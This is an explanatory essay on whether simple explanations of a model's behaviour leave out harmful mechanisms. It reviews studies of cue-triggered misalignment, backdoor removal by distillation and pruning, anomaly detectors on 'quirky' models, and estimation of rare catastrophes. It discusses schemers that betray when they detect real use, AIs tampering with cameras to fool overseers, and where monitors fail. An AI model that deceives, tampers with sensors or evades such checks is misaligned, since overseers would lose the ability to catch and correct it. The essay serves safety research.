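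The detection reading might still hold. The 90 answers are about 3% of the training examples. Suppose each example counts equally towards the behaviour that an explanation has to cover. If a test allows the explanation to leave out 5% of that behaviour, the explanation could omit the persona, and the test would then flag any answer that depended on it. If the test allows only 1%, the explanation would have to include the persona, and the test could miss the harm. Developers would need to choose the right threshold without knowing that the persona was there.

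Dubiński and colleagues also studied what happens when harmless training examples give a model a reason to behave harmfully only under a certain condition. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. A model that ignored whether a dish contained fish could not fit this data. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The training data contained poisoned fish recipes, but it had no harmful advice about boredom or money and did not link harm to the sea in general.

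Mixing insecure code with examples of a helpful assistant had the same result. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When it was told to format the answer as Python code, the rate was 25%. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good examples worked better, but the coding instruction still produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it.

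Misalignment that appears only when a model sees a cue is worse for someone who relies on tests than broad misalignment, because it is harder to notice. But it is more encouraging for the conjecture that simple explanations leave out harmful behaviour. Such a model has some internal step that responds to the cue, and an explanation of its good behaviour could treat that step as fixed. Nobody has shown that such an explanation exists for these models, but they look more like the model with a separate check than the one with a single goal.

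Models do not always learn the most general rule available. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), researchers trained a small add-on to make a language model respond to one phrase, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. They expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, because a general pattern should be more compact to store than a specific sequence of words. They tested 42 phrases and found that the model had learned something narrower. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise reports that harm spreads more readily between prompts with a similar underlying structure than between prompts in general. Guessing which rule is shorter is therefore a less reliable way to find out what a model has learned than testing it.

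### Simplified versions of a network

The removal reading involves rebuilding a model from an explanation. Researchers cannot yet do that, but they can simplify part of a network and check whether it still behaves the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified parts of small language models trained to match brackets. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

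The original models did this perfectly on new examples of a familiar kind and almost perfectly on arrangements of brackets they had never seen. They were correct about 75% of the time on deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the vectors that determine which parts of the input the second layer attends to, keeping only the directions in which these vectors varied most over a sample of training data.

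Simplified models with as few as four directions made almost the same predictions as the originals on familiar arrangements, but their predictions often differed on unfamiliar ones. A version with eight directions failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The simplified version kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost some of the detail needed for harder cases.

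A different simplification had the opposite effect. The original models can divide their attention among several earlier brackets, although models trained on this task tend to give almost all of it to one. Friedman and colleagues restricted the models to attend only to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified models matched the originals except on deeper nesting, where they did slightly better. Simplification can therefore remove a model's mistakes as well as its abilities, depending on how it is done.

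Similar gaps appeared in larger models trained to complete computer code. The models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gap came from simplifying a component that helps copy a name from earlier in the program. With that component simplified, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original model's 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% of the time on an unfamiliar language.

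None of these models did anything harmful, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about the conjecture. They do confirm that an explanation can fit a model's behaviour on its training data almost exactly and still leave out much of what the model does on other inputs, which the detection reading requires. But most of the behaviour that the simplification left out was correct. What it left out depended on how strongly the network represented a feature on the training data, which has no obvious connection with harm.

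*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) includes a small demonstration with a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard feature of its inputs. When researchers kept only the two directions in which the network's activations varied most, it still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance on the hard feature. A simplified account would probably leave out a harmful mechanism that relied on a weakly represented feature, but would keep one that relied on an easy feature.

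### Distillation

Distillation is another way to get a simpler model. Developers train a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher has a harmful mechanism that never affects those outputs, a student trained from scratch cannot learn it from them. It is less obvious which of the teacher's other mechanisms the student will learn.

Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, tested this with images that contained three clues to the right answer: a photograph of an object, a picture of an item of clothing, and the position of a box of random pixels. The box was by far the easiest to use. When the data for both the teacher and student models contained all three clues, the student learned to use the box and ignored the other two.

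Another of their experiments is more worrying for anyone who wants to replace an untrusted model with a clean copy. The teacher had learned the hard task of telling whether certain bits of the input contained an odd or even number of ones. The students' training data also contained an easier pattern that could predict the answer. Students never learned the hard task if the easier pattern was right in every example. They did learn it if some examples lacked the pattern, but they took longer when there were fewer such examples.

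In the first case, the teacher did what the developers wanted, but the student learned a shortcut that the teacher did not use. The student is right only while the shortcut works, like the circuit that reports what the camera shows. So distillation may remove a complicated mechanism that was unnecessary in training but add a simple one that causes harm later.

*Distilled Circuits* (2025) discusses evidence from language models that a student may reproduce its teacher's predictions using different mechanisms, which could make it less reliable on new inputs. So a student is not an explanation of its teacher, even when it is smaller and has almost the same outputs.

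A student that starts as a copy of the teacher presents a different difficulty, because distillation can remove its backdoor only if somebody has already found the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor by distilling a model into a copy of itself. The teacher sees an ordinary prompt, and the student sees the same prompt both with and without the trigger. Training then pushes the student to respond to both as the teacher responds to the ordinary one. The method does not need a clean model. But without the trigger in the student's prompts, the copy would already match the teacher on every prompt, so training would have nothing to correct and the backdoor would remain.

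### Pruning

Pruning simplifies a network by deleting parts of it. If a backdoor occupies a small, separate part of the network while general knowledge is spread throughout, careful pruning might remove the backdoor and keep most of the knowledge. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests this with five pruning methods, which delete up to 90% of the parts they target. The researchers had trained the backdoors into the models, so training had rewarded the harmful behaviour.

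One backdoor made models comply with requests they would normally refuse, and it worked about 21% of the time. Another changed the sentiment of the models' answers and worked 46% of the time. The researchers measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Backdoor and what the researchers deleted | Backdoor success before | Backdoor success after | MMLU score after |
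|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, half the attention heads | 21% | 10% | 43–45% |
| Refusal, half the layers that process each word separately | 21% | 7% | 43–45% |
| Refusal, half of all individual weights | 21% | 2% | 30% |
| Sentiment, half the heads or layers | 46% | 26% | 44% |

*ToxScreen* presents the first two rows as support for the idea because the models kept about 75% of their original score, but that score includes points anyone could get by guessing. For the sentiment backdoor, the MMLU score fell from 58% to 44%, so the model lost about 42% of its advantage over guessing. The backdoor's success rate fell by about 43%. On these figures, pruning damaged the backdoor and the model's knowledge almost equally.

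The result for refusals is somewhat better, particularly when the researchers deleted layers, but even then the backdoor worked a third as often as before. These results do not refute the removal reading, because pruning by size or position is a crude substitute for keeping the mechanisms identified in an explanation. They do show that developers cannot yet rely on simplification to remove harm, even when they know which harm they are looking for.

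### Detecting anomalies in "quirky" models

The detection reading has had the most direct tests, though their detectors use statistics about a network's activity and not explanations of its behaviour. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, did much of this work on "quirky" language models, which answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. For an addition problem, the faulty rule might give a plausible but wrong sum.

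*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an early detector. It reads the model's internal estimate of the right answer at every layer and records how these estimates normally vary on easy questions for Alice. It then measures how far a new case is from that range. The test is to distinguish hard questions for Bob from hard questions for Alice, neither of which the detector has seen.

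In the original version of the task, a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name Alice was missing from the prompt. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the task harder by using 16 names for each character and testing the detectors on names that had not appeared in the trusted examples. Detection became worse on most tasks, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from recognising the name.

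The experiments tested many kinds of detector on fine-tuned versions of two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random case of Bob's as more unusual than a random case of Alice's. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
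| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
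| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic in both models. On the other five tasks, the average score was about 0.69 for Mistral, while Llama's average of about 0.50 was no better than guessing. The best detectors scored higher, but developers could not know which detector would do best without examples of the bad behaviour.

Some of the failures are weaker evidence against the detectors than they seem. On three of the five tasks, Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little for a detector to find. In the science and population tasks, nearly all the right answers also unintentionally changed from "true" in the easy questions to "false" in the hard ones. The clearest failure is on the sentiment task, where both models learned the faulty behaviour but the average detector did no better than chance on either.

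Even a detector with a good score might miss most anomalous cases. Suppose a detector scores 0.9 and its ratings for normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width. If developers set the threshold so that only 1% of normal cases raise an alarm, the detector will catch about 30% of the anomalous ones.

It is also unclear what the successful detectors were detecting. One of the better ones for Mistral scored 0.84 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.81 when they would give different answers. The similar scores could be a good sign, since a mechanistic detector should flag a faulty method even when it gives the right answer. But a detector that responded only to which kind of character the prompt was about would get the same scores.

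Examining mechanisms more closely did not solve this. EleutherAI had developed detectors that estimate how much each part of a network affects its answer, which comes closer to explaining why the model gave it. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these consistently did better than detectors that used only activations. Detectors that examined a batch of new cases together did better than those that examined each case separately, but waiting for a batch is not much use if the first harmful action could be catastrophic.

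EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* gives a likely reason for the difference between the two models. Detectors worked well when the network's average internal state for Bob was far from its average state for Alice. This distance was smaller in Llama, although the faulty behaviour could still be obvious in Llama's answers. A small difference inside the network can therefore have a large effect on what it does, and a detector that relies on large differences will miss it.

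These results are stronger evidence against current detectors than against the detection reading. The detectors did not use an explanation of why the models answered Alice's questions correctly, so they could not check whether that explanation still applied. The quirky models were also an artificial case, because training had rewarded Bob's mistakes and those mistakes were new only to the detector. Detection may be harder when somebody is trying to avoid it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a method found the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, but for one type of model it missed about a quarter of those designed to evade it. EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority because its own results were discouraging, but said it might return to the problem with a substantially new approach.

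## Harmless behaviour that simple explanations also miss

A detector that catches every harmful act is of little use if it also raises an alarm at most harmless inputs. The detection reading of the conjecture allows this. It implies that when a model does harm, at least one small explanation of its training behaviour fails to cover what it does, but the same could be true when the model does something new and good.

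### The converse of the conjecture

A usable detector therefore also needs the converse of the detection reading to hold. That is, if the model behaves well on a new input, every small explanation of its training behaviour must cover that input.

If small explanations missed all harmful behaviour and nothing else, developers could flag every input that any small explanation failed to cover and never be wrong. In practice, small explanations can miss some harmless behaviour, as long as there are few enough false alarms for people to deal with.

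If developers let more explanations count as small, they are more likely to find one that leaves out the harm, but also more likely to find one that leaves out an honest action and so raises a false alarm. Using only the simplest explanation would cause fewer false alarms. According to ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, ARC initially hoped to do this, but came to think that it would not always work and turned to searching for any adequate explanation that fails on the new input.

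The main argument for the conjecture also implies that simple explanations can miss harmless behaviour. In that argument, the explanation replaces a schemer's decision to behave with the answer that the decision always gave in training, but it can also replace a harmless value that stayed constant in training. Suppose a model calculates people's ages by looking up the current year, and all its training took place in 2023. An explanation can replace the lookup with the number 2023 and still account for everything the model did in training. At the end of 2024, the model correctly says that someone born in 1990 is 34, but the explanation predicts 33, so the test flags the answer. The test was supposed to catch the AI that waits until day 50 in the same way, and it cannot distinguish an honest use of the date from a treacherous one.

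In the interview with Filan, Xu raised the problem of a model that has never seen the year 2024. Filan added that a change of year can affect a lot of a model's behaviour, and recalled Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which argued with users about what year it was.

### Rare but harmless reasons

False alarms can occur even when the world hasn't changed. In the earlier vault example, the diamond appeared safe for one of four reasons. Suppose there is a fifth, a dog that occasionally scares off a robber. The developers let an explanation leave out up to a share ε = 0.001 of the training behaviour.

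| Reason the diamond appears safe | Probability in training | Can the test drop it? | Score when it is the only reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.6 | No | 1 |
| A locked door stops the robber | 0.3 | No | 1 |
| A guard stops the robber | 0.0994 | No | 1 |
| A dog scares off the robber | 0.0005 | Yes | 0 |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.0001 | Yes | 0 |

Without the dog, the probabilities add up to 0.9995, more than the required 0.999. On a night when the dog saves the diamond, the test can therefore find an explanation that leaves the dog out, and the score is zero, as it is for tampering.

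One dog would cause a false alarm only once in 2,000 nights. But a thousand different harmless reasons, each with a probability of 0.0005, would account for half of all nights, and the test would flag every one of them. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post gives a more extreme case, with a billion equally important kinds of object permanence and an ε of one in a billion. The Center considers such failures mild and manageable. Developers could choose a smaller ε, or ask the AI for plans that rely on the various reasons in roughly their usual proportions.

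More data can justify a smaller ε. If developers check 10,000 nights and rule out tampering on all of them, the true rate of tampering is unlikely to be above 3 in 10,000. They can then set ε to 0.0003, and the test will keep the dog but still drop the tampering.

Xu calls this easier case, where new inputs come from the same source as the training data, the in-distribution problem. Suppose a monitor flags every mechanism that never appeared in training, and a harmless mechanism has probability p on each input. The mechanism causes a false alarm on the next input if it was absent from all N training inputs and then appears, which has probability:

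p × (1 − p)^N

For the dog, this is about 0.0003 after 1,000 nights and 0.000003 after 10,000. For any value of p, it is at most about 0.37/N. This supports Xu's estimate that the false-alarm rate should be around one over the size of the training set, as long as there are only a few rare mechanisms. With a thousand rare mechanisms, the rate could be as high as 370/N, but collecting more data would still reduce it.

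### New kinds of situation

More data of the same kind does not help with a reason that never occurs in that data. Xu calls this the out-of-distribution problem. The test can still flag every age the age calculator gives at the end of 2024, however many inputs from 2023 the calculator is given.

A robbery is a harder case, because the AI has to do something new to keep the diamond safe. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, "nobody tries to steal it" explains all of the training behaviour, and the test can drop everything else. The score is then zero whether the AI stops a robber with a clever defence or lets the robber take the diamond and doctors the cameras. No choice of ε separates the two, since neither happened in training. The Alignment Research Center writes in its post that anomaly detection "may work too well".

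Matolcsi describes a more elaborate defence in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A robber builds a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's nanobots, and the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. It is hard to say whether the diamond stayed there "for the usual reason". Matolcsi doubts that anyone can draw a boundary that separates sensor tampering from this battle.

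Others at ARC agreed that the test would wrongly flag some cases like this, but expected them to be rare and outlandish. Matolcsi expected false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drilling machine, but adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful, because nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could count. Some tasks, though, can only be done successfully for new reasons, such as finding a drug for a disease that nobody has ever cured.

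Existing detectors, which do not use explanations, have a similar problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that makes many small random changes to a network's weights and records how the network's loss on each input changes. If two inputs rely on the same mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector flags an input whose loss does not move with the losses on a small set of trusted examples. It scored at least 0.98 at recognising backdoors in language models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

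Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier with a backdoor. Pictures from an unrelated dataset of house numbers formed their own clusters, far from both normal images and images with the backdoor trigger. They reasonably count this as a success, since they aim to detect any unusual processing. But these pictures are not attacks, so someone who wanted to detect only attacks would count them as false alarms.

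Choosing a threshold does not solve this. Keenan and colleagues suggest, for example, setting it so that 5% of trusted examples raise an alarm. That would mean 50,000 alarms per million ordinary inputs, and it would not limit the alarm rate for new kinds of harmless input.

### Looking for the point where two sensors' histories meet

The Alignment Research Center's post proposes a way to accept the clever defence and still flag the tampering, but it says the problem does not seem fixable with only one sensor. The usual reason for a camera to show a diamond includes everything that led up to the picture, from the absence of robbers to the light entering the lens, and nothing singles out the diamond's safety as the part that matters.

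A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, can single out tampering. When nobody tries to steal the diamond, its presence in the vault causes both readings. The same is true when the AI stops a robber, although the earlier events are different. When the AI tampers with the camera and the plate, the readings don't depend on the diamond being safe. The test therefore looks for the latest common cause of the two readings and ignores how that cause came about. Xu writes that the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but may be in the vault "for any reason".

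This is the idea behind Xu's test for the wall and the five levers, which asks whether a sub-explanation can account for each sensor's new reading without accounting for their agreement. The causal links show why the answer differs:

| Link in the full explanation | Can a sub-explanation leave it out? |
|---|---|
| A safe diamond makes the two sensors agree | No, this accounts for their agreement in training |
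| The clever defence keeps the diamond safe | Not if the AI used the defence, because each reading depends on it |
| Tampering makes the camera look right | Not if someone tampered, because the camera's reading depends on it |
| Tampering makes the plate look right | Not if someone tampered, because the plate's reading depends on it |
| Tampering makes the two sensors agree | Yes, this accounts for almost none of their agreement in training |

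Only after a clever defence are the links that have to stay in enough to explain why the sensors agree.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through the same idea in a much simpler world. The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that change according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across empty space. Two sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of time steps. The second fires exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.01% of time steps, because gliders travel from one sensor to the other. This is a hundred times as often as the 0.0001% expected if the sensors were independent.

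In training, gliders form by chance in the random starting grid, but on a new input, a pattern called a glider gun produces them. These are real gliders, but an ordinary anomaly test would flag them because of where they came from. The latest common cause is a glider passing the first sensor, so a test based on it should accept them. That test should still reject a coincidence in which different gliders pass the first and second sensors.

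The repair helps only with novelty that comes before the common cause. Suppose a glider hits debris on its way to the second sensor and starts to fall apart, but then hits more debris that happens to restore it. ARC expects the test would probably not count this as a glider unless such accidents were common enough in training.

Something similar could happen if an AI improved the sensors. Filan gave the example of an AI that helps the people watching the camera feeds stay healthy and concentrate better, which might change how often their judgements agree. Xu thought people could keep control of such upgrades and make them slowly. For example, if they added a sixth camera to five existing ones, they could use the first five to check a new training set that included the sixth. This check would not work if someone replaced all the cameras at once.

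It is also unclear whether the two-sensor test makes sense mathematically, because a correlation is a property of many cases and the test requires explaining the correlation between the sensors on a single input. ARC thinks this is possible for one simple kind of heuristic argument, but does not know how far the method extends and is not sure the proposal will work.

### Looking for half-finished tampering

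The other proposed repair relies on the fragility of tampering, which can leave the cameras showing inconsistent scenes when it fails. If someone deletes half of the actions in an honest plan to protect the diamond, the AI may fail to lock the door and a robber may take the diamond, but every camera will then show the same empty vault. If someone deletes half of a plan to tamper with two cameras, one may show a diamond while the other shows an empty vault.

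To use this, developers would need a predictor of what the sensors would show if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions. They would flag a plan if any subset of its actions made the sensor readings inconsistent. In Xu's example, three levers build the wall, and the readings are consistent for all eight combinations of pulling or not pulling them. The other two levers each tamper with one sensor, and pulling only one of them makes the readings inconsistent.

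The test compares a plan with incomplete versions of itself, not with the training data. So it could in principle accept a defence unlike any training example, such as the battle between nanobots.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tried to use both ideas in practice. They built four datasets in which several measurements usually reveal the truth. In one, short programs protect or steal a diamond in a vault, and some replace the functions that report what the vault contains. The trusted examples use 29 simple types of action, and the others add 76 harder ones. The researchers scored each method on how well it separated honest successes from tampering among these other examples, so a method gained nothing by flagging everything unfamiliar.

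One method, based on the fragility of tampering, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, then applied it to cases where they all looked good. Another, inspired by the two-sensor idea, was meant to make the model's overall verdict depend on the truth rather than on signs of tampering with individual measurements.

Both methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond dataset. On a set of stories about an AI that has to make a profit and sometimes fakes its bank records, the classifier did best but was far from perfect, and the method based on the two-sensor idea performed poorly. Neither method beat the baselines at judging whether computer code was correct, but failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in that dataset, so the result is little evidence for or against the fragility idea. None of the datasets contained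 an AI that was trying to evade detection.

### Objections to the fragility test

Matolcsi calls the fragility of tampering a clever idea but has several objections. One is that a plan with n actions has 2^n subsets, more than a billion for a plan with 30 actions. Matolcsi is not very worried about this and expects an efficient search to be possible. Deleting one action at a time, for instance, takes only 30 tests. This would catch any plan in which a single missing action spoils the tampering with one camera but not the other, though it could miss a plan that includes backups.

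A more serious objection is that the AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Deleting the decision to hire them prevents all the tampering, so the cameras still agree. One possible answer is to instead delete parts of the explanation of why the plan works, such as the claim that the hired people will tamper with the first camera. But Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An explanation of an honest defence also relies on facts such as gravity being constant, and nobody knows whether the predicted picture would stay consistent if those facts were deleted.

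ARC's post on distinguishing mechanisms offers a partial reply, which is that developers can closely supervise an AI's actions and look for signs that it is delegating the tampering to someone else. ARC also advises against rejecting an approach too early because of such cases, since separate methods can often handle them. However, supervision might bring back some of the false alarms, because an AI that honestly protects a diamond may also have good reasons to hire people.

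A third problem arises when the robber tampers with the cameras. Suppose the AI protects both the diamond and every camera. If someone deletes half of its actions, the robber may tamper with some cameras but not others, making their images inconsistent. The test would then flag an AI that had done nothing wrong. Roger and colleagues already acknowledged this weakness in 2023, and according to Matolcsi, ARC has no proposed solution.

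Matolcsi also sees little connection between the fragility test and the rest of ARC's work. If an AI wrote its plans in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and run the predictor on the rest, without any explanation of the model. To the extent that the test works this way, it does not need the conjecture.

### Reviewing the alarms

Both repairs may be unnecessary if the only aim is to catch deceptive models. The Alignment Research Center's post argues that it may then be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to examine, though this would not help with tampering that fools them however long they look. The post adds that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be superhuman, because its plans could be too complicated for people to understand, provided the diamond appeared on camera for the usual reason.

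Xu told Filan that if researchers could solve only the in-distribution half of the problem, the solution might help with deceptive models, or perhaps only some of them, but would be much less useful against tampering. But Xu would be surprised by that outcome, and expected that solving one half would probably solve both.

Even a low rate of false alarms could create a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose a model handles a million inputs a day, the test flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, and the model attempts a betrayal once every ten days. Reviewers would have to examine about 10,000 harmless cases for each real one. Johnston and colleagues think anomaly detection may be effective in low-stakes applications, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

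Review also takes time, and the AI in the vault cannot wait for it when the nanobots arrive. Emergencies call for many unfamiliar but harmless actions, which would set off false alarms. A schemer may also have its best chance of success in an emergency, so a real alarm could come when reviewers have the most false ones to check.

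## Why estimating rare catastrophes needs the opposite property

Anomaly detection judges a model one action at a time, and an alarm may come too late for anyone to respond. Developers would do better to estimate how likely a model is to do something catastrophic before they deploy it. This is called low probability estimation, and much of the Alignment Research Center's current work is aimed at it. Both methods rely on explanations of the model, but low probability estimation needs an explanation that includes any harmful mechanism, while anomaly detection needs one that leaves it out.

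### What developers would estimate

The plan starts with a catastrophe detector C, which gives 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), C could be a group of AI models that carefully investigate whether the model is doing anything suspicious. C might take much longer to run than the model itself, so developers could not use it to check every output in daily use. They would instead estimate the average of C(M(x)) over a distribution D of inputs. This average is the probability p that the model M causes a catastrophe on an input from D. With the guesser G and a set of arguments Π, the estimate is:

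G(average of C(M(x)) over D | Π)

D can be much wider than the training distribution. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest that to detect a deceptive model, developers could use a distribution that gives some probability, however small, to every input the model might receive in use. They add that catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident.

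We can estimate p by running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes, but we need about 1/p inputs to expect one. The chance that n inputs contain no catastrophe is (1 − p)^n, so if p is one in ten million, a million test runs have a 90% chance of finding nothing. The same model will cause about 100 catastrophes over a billion inputs. If we find none in testing, we also can't tell whether p is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

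Knowing how the model works could save most of this effort. In ARC's example, C gives 1 only if an output has all three of certain properties, each with a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Direct sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate this, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million.

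### What an omission does to the estimate

Suppose a deceptive model betrays its developers whenever it sees a certain sign that it is in real use, and one in ten million inputs from D contains the sign. One explanation of the model treats its decision to behave well as fixed. Another includes the deliberation behind that decision and shows when the model would decide differently.

| Explanation | Anomaly test on a betrayal | Estimated chance of a catastrophe |
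|---|---|---|
| Treats the decision to behave as fixed | Raises an alarm | About 0 |
| Includes the deliberation | Raises no alarm | 1 in 10 million |

On the omission reading of the conjecture, the simplest explanation of a model's behaviour leaves out its harmful behaviour. That is good for anomaly detection but bad for estimating rare catastrophes, because it would lead developers to think the model was safe.

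A gap in the explanation triggers the alarm in anomaly detection but lowers the estimated risk in catastrophe estimation, because G assumes no structure beyond what Π describes. In estimation, G therefore models the unexplained part of the model as more or less random, and random outputs would almost never produce the long series of well-chosen actions that a coup takes.

So the two plans have trouble with different models. Anomaly detection fails on a schemer that makes no separate decision to behave. Estimation can still use the explanation of such a model, because any good explanation includes the scheming, but G would still have to work out how often the scheming leads to betrayal. Anomaly detection should catch a backdoor that never ran in training, whereas an estimator working from an explanation of the training behaviour would have no basis for predicting it.

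Omissions would also matter if developers trained the model to lower the estimate. *Competing with sampling* describes adjusting D to make catastrophes more likely while training M to make them less likely. If the estimate ignores a harmful mechanism, training to lower the estimate won't target that mechanism. Matolcsi thinks this use of the estimates is promising even with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind, but worries that training against an unreliable estimate would lower it without making the model safer.

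Even a correct estimate would not help with some triggers. In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factorise at present. Any distribution that developers could write down would give those factors an astronomically low probability. The estimate would be equally low, and Matolcsi expects that it would be indistinguishable from noise during training. ARC acknowledges the problem and wants D to be flexible enough to describe inputs that nobody can yet produce, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed way to do this.

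### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested four estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) was the model's top choice for what comes next on random inputs, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. They used eight kinds of input, usually with 256 target tokens for each. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

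Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that produce the target token, sample similar inputs more often, and then correct the estimate for this oversampling. One method changes the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The other two methods do not look for such inputs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The second, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activations on 65,000 inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes that the parts are independent, combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the token. QLD resembles a crude heuristic argument,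 because it assumes independence where nobody has pointed out a connection.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with a loss of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
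| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents ordinary sampling, which would almost always return zero. QLD did better than the constant guess but worse than both kinds of importance sampling, and its lead over the constant guess shrank from 32% in the smallest model to 18% in the largest. Using many more samples improved QLD only up to a point, which suggests that the assumption of independence caused the remaining error.

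In one respect, these losses make the methods look too good. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used a loss that stays finite at zero and scored the unadjusted estimates. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates tended to be too high.

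Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event is about as likely as 30 coin flips all landing heads. The method finds activations that come closer and closer to producing the token, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. When the loss penalised high and low estimates about equally, the new method beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when the loss penalised low estimates heavily. Someone checking for catastrophes would probably prefer a method that errs on the high side.

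None of these experiments involved a harmful mechanism, and a single token is much simpler than a plan to seize power. The failures of importance sampling are still relevant, because it returns zero whenever its search finds no example, and a schemer's trigger may be very hard to find. Wu and Hilton point out that a search is not always necessary, using the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic scrambling function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

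### Explaining scheming on a limited budget

When Matolcsi worked at ARC, ARC planned to limit the search for an explanation to a practical fraction of the compute used for training. A loss function would score the explanation, and the search would start with whatever was easiest and most important to explain. ARC hoped that by the time the compute ran out, the explanation would cover everything that could hide deception.

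Matolcsi objected in 2025 that nobody knows how to direct the budget to the right things. The search has to explain a model's scheming even if the scheming doesn't improve its training performance and leaving it out doesn't make the explanation more complicated. A score based on training performance doesn't reward this. But if the score also rewards explanations of things that don't affect performance, the search could use its whole budget on irrelevant ones.

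Matolcsi's example is a model that has learned that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. By most standards, an explanation that connected the two facts would be better than one that just listed them. The search might therefore use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned, before it reached the scheming. Matolcsi calls this the problem of capacity allocation.

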